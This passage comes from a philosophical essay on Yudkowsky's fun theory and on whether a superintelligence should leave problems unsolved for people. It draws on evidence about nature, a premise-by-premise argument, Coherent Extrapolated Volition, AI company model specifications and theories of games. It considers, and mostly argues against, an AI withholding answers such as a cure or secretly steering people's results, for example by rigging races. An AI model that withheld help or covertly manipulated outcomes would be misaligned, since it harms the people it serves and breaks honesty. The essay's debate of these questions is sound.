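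Positive feelings, such as alertness, inspiration and enthusiasm, rose more outdoors than in the simulation, by 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person outdoors did better than about four in five people with the simulation. Negative feelings tended to fall in both groups, with no clear difference. This is roughly what Yudkowsky would predict, since the simulations offered little beyond sight and sound. But participants knew which setting they were in, and four of the six studies had an unclear or high risk of bias on most criteria.

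Simulations do much better at relieving stress. *The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction* (Fan and Baharum, 2024) pooled ten articles with 886 participants and found almost no difference between the two (−0.01 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.15 to 0.12). A simulation with little sensory detail may be enough to calm people without making them feel more alive.

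There is some evidence that the form of the information matters as well as the amount. *Effects of immersion in a simulated natural environment on stress reduction* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated natural surroundings with simulated non-natural ones. Nature improved positive feelings by 0.27 standard deviations on ordinary screens, by 0.86 with moderately immersive equipment, such as a headset that tracked the wearer's head, and by 0.24 with headsets that also tracked the body. Li and colleagues suggest that the most immersive equipment made some people feel sick because they saw movement that their balance organs didn't detect. Only three studies used that equipment, so the drop may not hold up as more results come in.

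A more recent trial is evidence against a simple link between sensory bandwidth and well-being. In *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 120 people aged 65 or over to spend 20 minutes sitting in a Taipei park, watching a video of the same park in a headset, or sitting in a nearby urban area. On a scale from 10 to 50, positive feelings improved by 3.9 points more in the real park than in the urban area, and by 2.8 points more in the virtual park. The urban group used all their senses in the ordinary way, yet they gained less than the people watching a video. What people see and hear evidently matters too, so we can't learn much about sensory richness in general from studies of nature.

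These experiments last only minutes. The best longer-term evidence comes from a randomised trial of 541 derelict lots in Philadelphia, grouped into 110 clusters, which South, Hohl and colleagues reported in *Effect of Greening Vacant Land on Mental Health of Community-Dwelling Adults* (2018). Workers cleared some lots and planted them with grass and a few trees, cleared rubbish from others, and left the rest alone. The researchers interviewed residents in the 18 months before the work and the 18 months after it, and analysed data from 342 people.

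People near the greened lots reported feeling depressed 41.5 per cent less than people near untouched ones (confidence interval 5.9 to 63.6). The raw figures show a smaller difference. The share who felt depressed more often than "some of the time" fell from 15.2 to 10.5 per cent near greened lots, and from 11.8 to 8.7 per cent near untouched ones. The drop in overall poor mental health narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Clearing rubbish alone had no significant effect, but South and colleagues didn't compare it directly with greening, so they can't say how much the grass added.

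The trial is good evidence that changing people's surroundings can change how they feel. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's mechanism, because a tidy lawn might also make a street feel safer or better cared for. The trial also measured distress, and fun theory is about people who have already escaped most of that. Max Planck Society's *When nature not only restores, but fortifies* describes a review that found 45 studies of how nature helps people recover from strain, but only 8 of whether it benefits people who aren't stressed or tired to begin with. All eight reported improvements.

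### Enriching lives without leaving problems unsolved

The Pennsylvania Horticultural Society greened its share of the lots in two months. A superintelligence could do the same for every street in the world and replace the windowless offices, while also curing cancer and proving every theorem it could. Improving dull surroundings doesn't require it to hold back, so sensory richness by itself doesn't support the strong claim.

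Some activities that engage the senses depend on an unsolved problem. A farmer spends her days among soil and weather because people need food, and if machines grew all of it, she might stop going outside. But she could still dig the field, and the soil would feel the same. If she found digging pointless because nobody needed the potatoes, she would have lost a purpose rather than a sensory experience.

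The tiger doesn't have to be dangerous, either. An AI could provide one that always ran slightly slower than the person it was chasing. The contest would be a fraud, like the race in which an AI secretly slows the other runners, but the person's legs and lungs would work just as hard.

The potato chip example does give a superintelligence a reason to hold back from making empty activities irresistible. But this kind of restraint, like declining to design a nerve poison, leaves no worthwhile problem unsolved.

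The theorem-lover might gain more than the farmer from a superintelligence's help. If it could safely give her a new sense for algebra, she might feel the structure of a proof as directly as she feels the shape of a stone in her hand. The sense would work just as well on a proof the superintelligence had already finished.

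## The argument from these ingredients to AI restraint, premise by premise

Anyone who thinks the superintelligence should leave the theorem-lover's proof to her can't rely on sensory richness and has to argue from the other three ingredients, probably along these lines:

1. A good life needs the ingredients.
2. The ingredients need problems that the person has not solved.
3. Such problems remain only if the superintelligence leaves them unsolved.
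4. The gain from leaving them unsolved outweighs the cost.
5. So the superintelligence should leave them unsolved.

The fifth line is the strong claim. A reader could easily take this argument from Yudkowsky's essays, though he doesn't set it out in this form. Each step sounds reasonable on a quick reading.

### What a good life needs

The word "needs" in the first premise is too strong. Many people live well with little novelty, and some do excellent work with hardly any strain. Yudkowsky judges a feature of life by whether people would want it on reflection, so he can accept that a life without one of the ingredients might still be good. A safer claim is that most lives go better with the ingredients. The argument still works with this weaker premise, but the ingredients must then be weighed against other goods, such as health, and the argument depends more on the fourth premise.

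Complex novelty supports the second premise most directly, because nobody can learn what she already knows. High challenge also supports it if "problem" covers anything a person might fail at, including a race she has run before. Someone who lives by her own strength needs tasks that nobody has done for her, but these can be familiar, like baking bread for the hundredth time. Sensory richness doesn't support the premise, since a person can feel the sun on her shoulders without solving anything.

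Even for the ingredients that support it, the second premise covers only problems that the particular person has not solved, such as the Rubik's Cube for Yudkowsky as a child.

### The gap in the third premise

The third premise moves from problems that a person hasn't solved to problems that the superintelligence hasn't solved. Let S(x, p) mean that x has solved problem p. All that the second premise requires is

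∀x ∃p ¬S(x, p)

In words, for every person x there is some problem p that x has not solved. The strong claim requires something else:

∃p ∀y ¬S(y, p)

This means there is some problem p that nobody has solved, where y can be the superintelligence as well as any person. The first formula lets the problem differ from person to person, while the second requires one problem to be unsolved for all. The second implies the first, but not the other way around, and even a problem that nobody has solved is of little use to someone if it is far beyond her.

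Suppose there are only two puzzles in the world, a crossword and a sudoku. Carla has solved the crossword and Dev has solved the sudoku. Each of them still has a puzzle to do, even though both puzzles have been solved. If a superintelligence solves both and keeps quiet, Carla and Dev have as much to do as before.

The Cube is a real example. In 2010 the programmer Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues showed that each of the Cube's roughly 43 quintillion positions can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets, used symmetry to avoid checking most of them, and ran a program that solved every position in the rest within 20 moves. Google donated the computing, which took about 35 years of processor time spread over many machines. Anyone can now download a program that finds a very short solution in seconds.

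People still learn the Cube and race each other to solve it. Racers usually take far more than 20 moves, because they want patterns they can recognise and carry out quickly. Competitions also include an event where people get an hour to find the shortest solution they can, using only paper and a few cubes. The competitors know that computers are much better at this.

The Cube is a counterexample that shows the third premise doesn't follow from the second, but other worthwhile problems may not be like it. Nobody was waiting for the Cube's solution, and anyone who dislikes working on a solved puzzle could have taken up something else, so the people who still race to solve it are the ones who don't mind.

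A defender of the argument could therefore change the second premise to say that people need problems *nobody* has solved. This would make the third premise much more plausible, but the ingredients would support the second premise much less, because complex novelty requires unsolved problems only for people who want to be first.

The defender could instead say that a finished answer spoils the work even for people who don't look at it, which is Yudkowsky's point about shortcuts. But on his account, the offer of a shortcut spoils the work, and a superintelligence could withdraw that offer by refusing to reveal the answer. It would have to leave the problem unsolved only if the mere existence of an answer spoiled the work.

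The third premise is most convincing for results that can happen only once, such as a cure or a published proof. But other people are often waiting for such results, and leaving the problems unsolved harms them. When nobody is waiting, as with the Cube, the superintelligence can usually solve the problem without taking anything away from anyone. The argument works only where a result can't be repeated, someone badly wants to be the one who achieves it, and waiting does little harm to everyone else.

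### Five kinds of restraint

The argument also treats restraint as a single thing, but a superintelligence could hold back in at least five ways:

- Not solving: it never works out the answer.
- Solving but not telling: it works out the answer and keeps it secret, even from people who ask.
- Telling only when asked: it has the answer but doesn't volunteer it.
- Staying out of a contest: it neither competes against people nor helps any of the competitors.
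- Not steering results: it doesn't adjust its help to bring a person to an outcome that it has picked for her.

The superintelligence satisfies the strong claim only if it leaves the problem unsolved. For anyone waiting for the result, solving it and keeping the answer secret is just as bad as not solving it, because a patient dies whether the cure is unknown or withheld. Secrecy also requires the superintelligence to refuse sincere questions or lie about what it knows. The one practical advantage of secrecy is that the answer would be ready in an emergency.

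Yudkowsky's essays give more support to an AI waiting to be asked than to one withholding the answer. One of the *31 Laws of Fun* is that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out for themselves "is not always helping them". That is a reason not to volunteer the end of a proof, but little reason to keep it from someone who has thought about the proof for ten years and now wants to know.

The weakness of telling only when asked is that the theorem-lover might ask on one bad evening and regret it the next morning, and she can't unlearn the proof. Yudkowsky thinks dangerous options need difficult locks. A mild lock would help her here. She could tell the superintelligence in advance to wait a week before answering such a request.

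The table below gives a judgment on whether each ingredient supports each kind of restraint.

| Ingredient | Not solving | Solving but not telling | Telling only when asked | Staying out of a contest | Not steering results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High challenge | Only if the existence of an answer spoils the effort | Only if an available answer spoils the effort | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex novelty | Only for people who need to be first | No | Yes | No | No |
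| Living by one's own strength | Sometimes, for decisions people want to make themselves | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sensory richness | No | No | No | No | No |

Three of the four ingredients support having the AI give answers only when asked. This is one of the kinds of restraint that deprive people of the least, because anyone who wants an answer can have it. The ingredients support having the AI leave problems unsolved only under certain conditions. Living by one's own strength doesn't favour secrecy, because people who can't find out how their world works are less able to act in it.

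### A disease, a theorem, a mountain and a quarrel

The fourth premise compares a gain with a cost, and it is easy to overstate the gain. Suppose N people would enjoy working on a problem. Each gets a benefit v from it if the superintelligence has left it unsolved, and a smaller benefit w if the superintelligence has solved it but tells only those who ask. Let C be the total cost to everyone else of not having the answer. Leaving the problem unsolved is better only if

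N(v − w) > C

Only the difference between v and w counts in favour of leaving the problem alone. People who defend restraint tend to think of the whole benefit, Nv, but most of that may remain after the superintelligence has solved it, as it does with the Cube.

If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and 200 researchers are working on it, leaving it uncured for a year is justified only if being given the cure would deprive each researcher of something worth more than 500 lives. No ingredient is worth nearly that much, which is why Yudkowsky would take the cancer cure from the alien. Keeping a known cure secret would lead to the same deaths, and revealing it only when asked would hardly count as restraint, since someone would ask almost immediately. The superintelligence should still not steer people's decisions, though. If a patient understood the cure and refused it for herself, curing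 her in secret would take away a decision that was hers.

With a theorem, C is often small because few people suffer while a conjecture stays open, although other mathematicians may want to build on it and some proofs turn out to have unexpected uses. The difference between v and w could be large for someone who has always wanted to be the first to prove something. Theorems are the best case for leaving problems unsolved, but the superintelligence would have to keep setting new ones aside as people solved the old ones. And v may be smaller than it looks, since being first means less to some people when they know the superintelligence held back for them.

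For a mountain climb, the third premise fails. Helicopters can already put people on many summits, and nobody thinks this has used up the challenge of climbing them. Even an unclimbed peak stays unclimbed if a drone lands on it, because climbers count only ascents by people. The climber mainly needs the superintelligence not to steer, for example by secretly taking some of her weight on the rope. She might also prefer to read the rock herself and get advice only when she asks. Any sensible version of that rule would still let the superintelligence warn her about an avalanche. The superintelligence could also rescue her after a fall without climbing any of the mountain for her.

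The quarrel is the most awkward of the four cases. Two old friends have fallen out over a loan, and a superintelligence that understood them both could write an apology that would end the quarrel. If one friend sends that apology as his own, the other will take it as a sign that he has understood what he did, which it isn't. Arranging a seemingly chance meeting when both are in the right mood would be less dishonest, but it would still be steering them. It seems better for the superintelligence to leave the quarrel to them, advise either one who asks, and step in if it turns violent.

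This seems to give the strong claim a little support, because the superintelligence leaves alone a problem that it could solve. Opponents can reply that it couldn't solve this one, because the friends want to forgive each other for reasons of their own, and nobody else can do that for them. If so, the superintelligence isn't withholding a solution, and the strong claim gets no support. The reply is convincing for the apology but less so for the chance meeting, since friends often make up after a lucky encounter and don't think less of the result.

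Quarrels also count against the third premise more generally, because people start new ones all the time. In his advice to authors at the end of *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky says life will never become boringly easy for characters who can still make things difficult for each other. Some of these difficulties are worth having only up to a point. He thinks a good future shouldn't be "pointlessly, unresolvably frustrating", and when people have a problem they can't solve, he would nudge the circumstances until they could. This is a useful alternative to both solving the problem for them and leaving it alone. For example, a superintelligence could pay off the loan's interest so that the friends had only the insult left to deal with.

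### What people would want if they knew more

Even if the gain outweighs the loss for some theorem, someone still has to choose how to weigh a mathematician's pride of discovery against a reader's curiosity. If the programmers choose, they decide for everybody. To avoid this, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, four years before his essays on fun, that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want and act on that, so that the programmers wouldn't get a bigger vote than anyone else.

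Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Giving Fred box A would be obedient but unhelpful, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He then lists ways to help, such as advising Fred to ask for the other box, opening both boxes, handing him box B, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Another is to let Fred make his own mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time.

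Each of these involves a different amount of restraint. To know which one Fred would prefer, you need to know how much he wants to find the diamond himself, not just that he wants it.

Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky adds that they would have "grown up farther together", because people change their minds by living with others. The volition is coherent where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough to combine. In his example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

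Unlike in the five-step argument, the ingredients here are evidence about what people would want on reflection, and the superintelligence doesn't have to treat them as rules. It holds back only if people would want it to. For example, it leaves some theorems unproved if people would want that, but it supplies the proofs if they would rather have them, even if a philosopher argues that challenge is good for people.

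The words "knew more" create a difficulty, because a version of the theorem-lover who knew everything relevant would already know the proof and have nothing left to discover. She could still have a view about what should happen to her present self, just as someone who has read a detective story can want a friend to read it without being told who did it.

Yudkowsky guessed that people's volitions would be for the superintelligence to give human civilisation emergency first aid, but "not do humanity's work on our behalf, or decide our futures for us". This is the closest he comes to the strong claim, but whether it amounts to that claim depends on what counts as humanity's work. Curing a plague is surely first aid, while proving theorems and deciding how a town should look sound more like humanity's work. He also had a practical reason to hope that people would want so little. A superintelligence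 that only had to know which emergencies to deal with would need only a rough picture of their wishes.

He also wanted people to do their own thinking about values. "We should invent our own philosophies," he writes, because people who kept asking their extrapolated selves for answers might end up with no other way of finding any. A superintelligence might hurt people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning about what they would want. So here he goes further than he does in the laws. He recommends that it not tell people what they would want, and would rather it "shut up and help".

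Samantha Atkins, a reader, objected that this was still a gift from something alien, which would fix what humanity could not, and asked why people shouldn't improve themselves instead. Yudkowsky replied that he saw the arrangement as temporary, a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. He also said that the people who built and paid for the AI would be human and would have meant it to fix things, so this was, at a very abstract level, "a case of humanity solving its own problems". That is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but it won't satisfy the theorem-lover, because if her neighbour builds a machine that proves her theorem, she still hasn't proved it herself.

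The proposal could also produce restraint for a reason unrelated to challenge or novelty. Yudkowsky wanted the superintelligence to require much more agreement before pushing humanity toward a particular future than before blocking one. Suppose it found an 80 per cent chance that our distant descendants would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks it shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the superintelligence should keep the options open and wait.

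If people were deeply divided over whether machines should finish mathematics, such a superintelligence might leave mathematics alone until they agreed, because it could always publish a proof later but could not easily take one back. This restraint would come from uncertainty. Yudkowsky was unsure of the details and revised the paper two days after writing it. He came to regard his rules about agreement as a guess about a pleasant place to live, and thought the first superintelligence might replace them with something better.

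He also warned against letting people use the idea on each other. He thought that in ordinary life you shouldn't act on your theory of what a friend really wants beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought people were too bad at this kind of extrapolation, and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. Different precautions, he thought, would apply to a superintelligence.

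### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Today's AI companies ask their models to behave more like Fred's friend. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. It explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Human agency in this sense is close to living by one's own strength. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

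In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Model Spec passage most relevant to extrapolated volition. OpenAI doesn't want its models to follow instructions only literally, but it warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. In its example, a user is about to send an angry email that she may regret. The model can point this out and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

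An AI that implemented extrapolated volition would do exactly what that last sentence rules out, at least for humanity as a whole. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI is writing about assistants that deal with one person at a time and can ask her what she wants. Yudkowsky gave people much the same advice about dealing with their friends. Warning someone about an angry email is also an easy example, since hardly anyone objects to it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

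*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Under it, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it her way. Claude should also care about her long-term flourishing as well as what she wants at the moment, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

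These instructions can conflict when someone relies on a model too much. Suppose a student asks Claude for the answer to every exercise. Her immediate desire is for the answers, but her long-term flourishing probably depends on learning to find them. Refusing would be paternalistic if she only needed to check her work. Claude could ask whether she wanted the answer or help finding it, or it could offer a hint first and give the answer if she still asked for it. OpenAI's aim of strengthening people's ability to act for themselves would suggest much the same approach.

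Both companies therefore clearly ask for one of the five kinds of restraint, not steering a person's results. They give less support to telling only when asked. OpenAI wants its models to raise consequences that a user has overlooked. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, but not necessarily to fix them, so the programmer decides what to do. Solving but not telling would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency, under which a model should be truthful about what it knows.

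The companies lean against leaving problems unsolved. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI to be widely available so that more people can use it to solve hard problems. People would still do the solving, though with a good deal of help. Askell and colleagues go further. They hope that many copies of Claude, working on their own, could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, defeat ancient diseases and solve problems that have "stumped humanity for generations". They also warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

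These documents are instructions for products that people use now, not descriptions of an ideal superintelligence, and both companies concede that their models don't always follow them. A company that sells an AI's help also has a commercial reason to prefer an AI that solves problems, and Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic needs Claude to be helpful to operate. So the documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what people would want on reflection. In the autumn of 2026, the two companies' models helped to settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and neither company left those problems for the theorem-lover to solve.

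## Whether challenges that people set themselves are enough

The theorem-lover can't count on anyone to leave problems for her, but she can still set her own. She could set aside the machine's proof and try to prove the theorem herself, using only a pencil and the textbooks she already owns. If such challenges are worthwhile, the modest claim is easy to satisfy, because people can invent as many as they like no matter what the superintelligence has solved.

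### What makes something a game

Her plan counts as a game by the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Thomas Hurka (2019) calls the book an affectionate parody of a Platonic dialogue. Aesop's grasshopper, who has played all summer and has no food for the winter, takes the role of Socrates and explains why he would rather starve than give up games.

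Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has three parts. First, players have a goal that you could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for a game. Second, constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Third, players have the lusory attitude, meaning they accept the rules because the rules make the game possible.

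The third part excludes a good deal of hard work. Hurka's half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006) gives the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a mechanical harvester. His method is inefficient, but he isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine. The theorem-lover would be in the same position if she worked without the proof only because the superintelligence refused to show it to her. A superintelligence can't make her welcome the obstacle it creates by holding back.

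Suits also distinguished the prelusory goal from the goal of winning, since winning makes sense only within a particular game. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he adds that the goal of taking part is, strictly speaking, not part of the game. A golfer may want to get the ball in the hole, score below par and spend a pleasant afternoon with her brother, and she can enjoy the afternoon even if she doesn't score below par.

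### Building houses by hand in utopia

The Grasshopper describes a utopia where people get whatever they want at once, including beautiful houses, complete scientific knowledge and ideal lovers. Eventually they get restless. One of them decides to build houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Others go back to scientific research, although the answers are already available. These people are choosing an inefficient method for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition they are playing games. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of human existence, since it is what people would do once they needed nothing.

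That conclusion doesn't follow. People often read the newspaper after dinner, when they are no longer hungry, but this doesn't make the newspaper better than the dinner. Hurka isn't persuaded either, and thinks many other states and activities are about as valuable as games. Suits wanted to show that games are the best thing in life, but the modest claim requires only that they be worthwhile.

Nobody has ever lived in a culture where no activity serves a further purpose, and Yorke (2019) argues in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* that we can't imagine what games people would play there. We therefore have no good reason to believe Suits's claim that those games would make an ideal life. This is a fair criticism of the ideal, but someone who defends only the modest claim can point to golf and chess, which people already find worthwhile. Golf might still lose its appeal if people had nothing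 to take a break from.

Yorke also explains that, for Suits, an activity that you have to do for any reason isn't a game. So if a superintelligence prescribed two hours of chess a day to its listless citizens, the people who obeyed wouldn't be playing a game in Suits's sense. It could offer them chessboards and opponents, but they would have to choose to play.

### Why a hard game might be worth playing

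Hurka argues that getting a ball into a hole can have value even if the ball's being there has none, because the rules of a good game make success difficult, and difficulty is a large part of what makes reaching a goal an achievement. Rock, paper, scissors meets Suits's definition of a game but is hardly a challenge, and Hurka doesn't claim much value for it.

He offers a simple model of how much an achievement is worth. Each goal you reach counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal you reached as a means to it. If goal i had mᵢ other goals beneath it, the total is

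V = Σ(1 + mᵢ)

Suppose a climber reaches a summit by completing two stages, each of which requires two smaller steps. The four steps are worth 1 each, the two stages 3 each, and the summit 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth 7 in total. If bad luck stops her just below the summit, she misses the 7 for reaching it and gets 10. If a helicopter takes her to the top, she gets 1.

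Hurka admits that the numbers are artificial, but the model has a consequence that he doesn't draw out. It counts only what the climber did, so a helicopter that she could have taken but didn't doesn't reduce her 17 units. On this model, a superintelligence that could do everything wouldn't reduce the value of people's own achievements in games.

John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of the paper, objected that people would then have reason to play very hard, miserably dull games, such as counting every blade of grass on a lawn. Hurka's model allows a reply, because he suggests that a string of goals of the same repetitive type may have little value. If so, counting the grass would have little value, and so would making most of Peer's table legs.

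Hurka thinks people who play for love of the game get a second good. If difficulty is valuable, then loving an activity because it is difficult is also valuable, just as it is good to be pleased by someone else's happiness. His example is the baseball player Pete Rose, whom many people disliked for the lengths he would go to to win. Late in the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, a game his team went on to lose, Rose told the opposing team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. A golfer who plays purely for money is still playing real golf but misses this second good. In a world where nobody needs money, everyone who plays would presumably be an amateur.

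C. Thi Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, accepts Suits's definition but thinks difficulty explains too little. In what he calls striving play, people take up a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it, and they often value the quality of that struggle, which can be elegant, dramatic or even comically inept. He points out that most guidebooks for rock climbers rate each climb for both difficulty and quality, with quality usually scored from zero to four stars. Many easy climbs have four stars and many hard ones have none. Many climbers who visit a distant area look for climbs with high star ratings. Similarly, a board-game critic he admires gave two very hard railway games, about equal in difficulty, scores of 9.5 and 3.5 out of 10.

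Hurka (2022) grants that such experiences have worth, but doubts that they contribute as much to the value of games as difficult achievement does. The guidebooks are good evidence that climbers want more than difficulty, but weaker evidence about what is most valuable in climbing, since people don't always choose the most admirable option.

Which of them is right hardly matters for the modest claim, since neither view requires anyone to need the result. But people who aren't very good at things fare better under Nguyen's view. He describes himself as terrible at climbing after years of effort, and holds that a struggling novice may have a more valuable inner experience than an expert who moves automatically. A reader of *Complex Novelty* complained that pleasure comes from achievement, that the AIs would do everything better, and that only a few people ever get close enough to the top of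 a sport to keep training. If Nguyen is right, this reader was wrong to assume that you need to be near the top.

### A life of games after work

John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) applies Suits's idea to a world where machines do most jobs and people have enough to live on. He sees a paradox in the usual hope that people would spend their free time on better things, such as science and the relief of suffering. Machines good enough to replace the dull jobs would probably also take over this work, or make it so easy that human help counted for little.

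One solution would be to enhance people so that they could keep up with the machines. Danaher used to favour this, but he now worries that the technology may not arrive in time, and that it might draw people back into work if it did. He now recommends that people leave discovery and production largely to machines and devote themselves to family, friends and games.

He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial and that its players must know this. Trivial here means that winning doesn't make the world a better place, except by accident. This rules out counting a pointless office job as a game, because a person who loses that job may end up destitute. Not everything inside a game is trivial, since players can form real friendships, develop real skills and feel real pain.

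Danaher's first argument for such a life is that people flourish through craft, when they care about doing something well for its own sake, and that economic pressure distorts this. A potter who has to sell forty mugs a week can't spend a month getting one glaze right, but she could if she didn't have to sell them. This is persuasive for potters who already love glazes, but it offers less to someone who liked running a pottery because other people used her mugs.

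Danaher's opening comparison, with the roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home, may put readers off. Many see their withdrawal as a serious mental health condition, but he suggests that it also hints at a solution. Isolation is probably among the worst things about such a life, though, and his proposal leaves plenty of time for company. The anarchist Bob Black, whom he quotes in an earlier piece for IEET, imagined the end of work as "a collective adventure in generalized joy", which sounds more inviting. Lueje Seeger and Wachter, who examine Danaher's proposal in an article on automation and meaning, agree with him at least that people could lead meaningful lives without paid work.

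### One great game after another

Yudkowsky complains that computer games are only "synthetic work". Suits would answer that players want the effort, whereas a farmer only puts up with it. Yudkowsky would accept that for a single game, but he doubts that a whole life of games would be enough.

In "Emotional Involvement" (6 January 2009), Yudkowsky says that some video games have moved him to tears, but none was as powerful as significantly helping one real person. He thinks this is because nothing follows from a game once you put it away. Even if the games were difficult, novel and rich in sensation, life would still be what *31 Laws of Fun* calls "a series of disconnected episodes". He would rather attach strong emotions to events with long-term effects, such as creating a child, than adjust people to care more about isolated games.

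A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* replied that Yudkowsky seemed to assume nothing could carry over from one virtual experience to the next, and pointed out that people can discuss, learn from and share them. One reader of "Emotional Involvement" was still shaken by irrational decisions in strategy games he had played and recorded years before. Another thought competition could have lasting consequences through the strength people gain and their dealings with each other, but doubted that anyone could sustain a life on games alone and recommended adding some science, art and politics.

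The objection is strong when applied to a person who plays a hundred unrelated games alone. It is much weaker when applied to someone who has spent forty years in the same chess club, where she has old rivals, a style that younger members copy, and perhaps a husband she met at a game. Her games have consequences for her and for people she cares about, even though nobody depends on them for food. Yudkowsky asks for a life whose parts connect, and a superintelligence doesn't have to leave anything unsolved to make that possible.

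Some readers of *Complex Novelty* thought fun needed more than consequences. One argued that fun comes from overcoming adversity, and predicted that people with no natural challenges left would turn to continual violent strife. A game designer answered that most games pose no real threat to the player and that fun is about learning new skills. Someone else pointed out that two people playing chess have all the strife they need.

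### Finding out that it was only a game

Suits raises a darker objection near the end of his own book, *The Grasshopper*. His hero has a vision of utopians who decide that if their lives are merely games, they are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses built by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. They come to see the computers as enemies and pass laws against using them. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival, and anyone who learned that they are not would feel that his whole life had been nothing.

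These people couldn't bear to have finished, so they imposed the strong claim by law and stopped the machines from helping. The result is odd even on Suits's terms. The founders are playing a game, since they chose to forbid an efficient method, but their grandchildren don't know that anyone chose it. The grandchildren build houses because they think they must, as the farmer harvests by hand, so they lack the attitude that would make it play. The work has also become necessary, because without the machines people have to build the houses themselves.

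The story is a good argument against deceiving people. Marathon runners aren't devastated to hear that nobody needed them to run, because they knew it when they signed up. Danaher's condition that players must know their game is trivial would protect players in the same way. But honesty only prevents the shock of finding out. Some people would feel from the start that a life of games was beneath them, and the modest claim covers them too.

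### Whether the goal has to be worthwhile

The philosopher Susan Wolf can explain why they might feel this. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life gets its meaning from active engagement with things that are worth loving, and that loving something isn't enough by itself. She discusses a version of the Sisyphus myth in which the gods make him enjoy rolling his stone up the hill forever, and she doesn't think his enjoyment makes the task meaningful. She has similar doubts about someone who finds fulfilment in endless crossword puzzles.

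A golfer can answer that she loves playing well, not having the ball in the hole. If Hurka is right that doing difficult things has value in itself, then playing well is worth loving. He thinks games are the clearest case of a value that lies entirely in the process, because there is nothing else in a game to value. By that standard Sisyphus still fails, since one push is much like another and the stone always rolls back. The crossword solver does better if she takes on harder puzzles and keeps improving.

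Hurka himself limits this reply. He thinks freeing a nation from oppression is better than winning an equally difficult chess tournament, both in itself and in its effects, and that Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Garry Kasparov. So if people in Suits's utopia played at farming and medicine while a button could produce all the food and cures, they would miss the distinctive good of feeding or curing anyone.

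That is a loss, but it doesn't follow that anyone should prevent it. Hurka compares the loss to the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain. Moore thought such compassion a great good, yet it would be monstrous to hurt people so that others could feel it. Keeping a disease uncured so that doctors could be more like Mandela would be wrong for the same reason. Utopia would still contain love, knowledge and pleasure, and Wolf's requirement allows a person to find meaning in her children or in music without winning anything.

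### Taking a car to the finish line

A reader of *Complex Novelty* imagined people copying insights from brain to brain, and posed a dilemma. Copying an insight takes no true effort, but people who ignore that quick method and work for the insight themselves haven't won a true victory. The same dilemma applies to every challenge that people set themselves.

A marathon runner could reach the finish line faster by car. At the 1904 Olympics, Fred Lorz dropped out of the marathon with cramp, rode about eleven miles in a car, and then jogged into the stadium ahead of everyone else. The crowd cheered him until officials found out. Lorz said it had been a joke, and he is not considered the champion. He had reached the finish line, which was the prelusory goal, without running the whole race.

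The other runners weren't pretending that cars didn't exist; some were breathing the dust from the officials' cars. They accepted a rule against riding, and running was the only way to do what they had set out to do. In a game, you can win only by means that the rules allow, so the dilemma is wrong to assume that the quick and slow methods lead to the same goal.

The marathon commemorates a run where the dilemma does hold. According to legend, a messenger ran from Marathon to Athens with news of a Greek victory, then collapsed and died. Unlike a modern marathon runner, who wants to run the distance, he wanted the Athenians to hear the news. If someone had offered him a car and he had run anyway, he would have delayed the news for no reason, and his arrival would not have been a victory.

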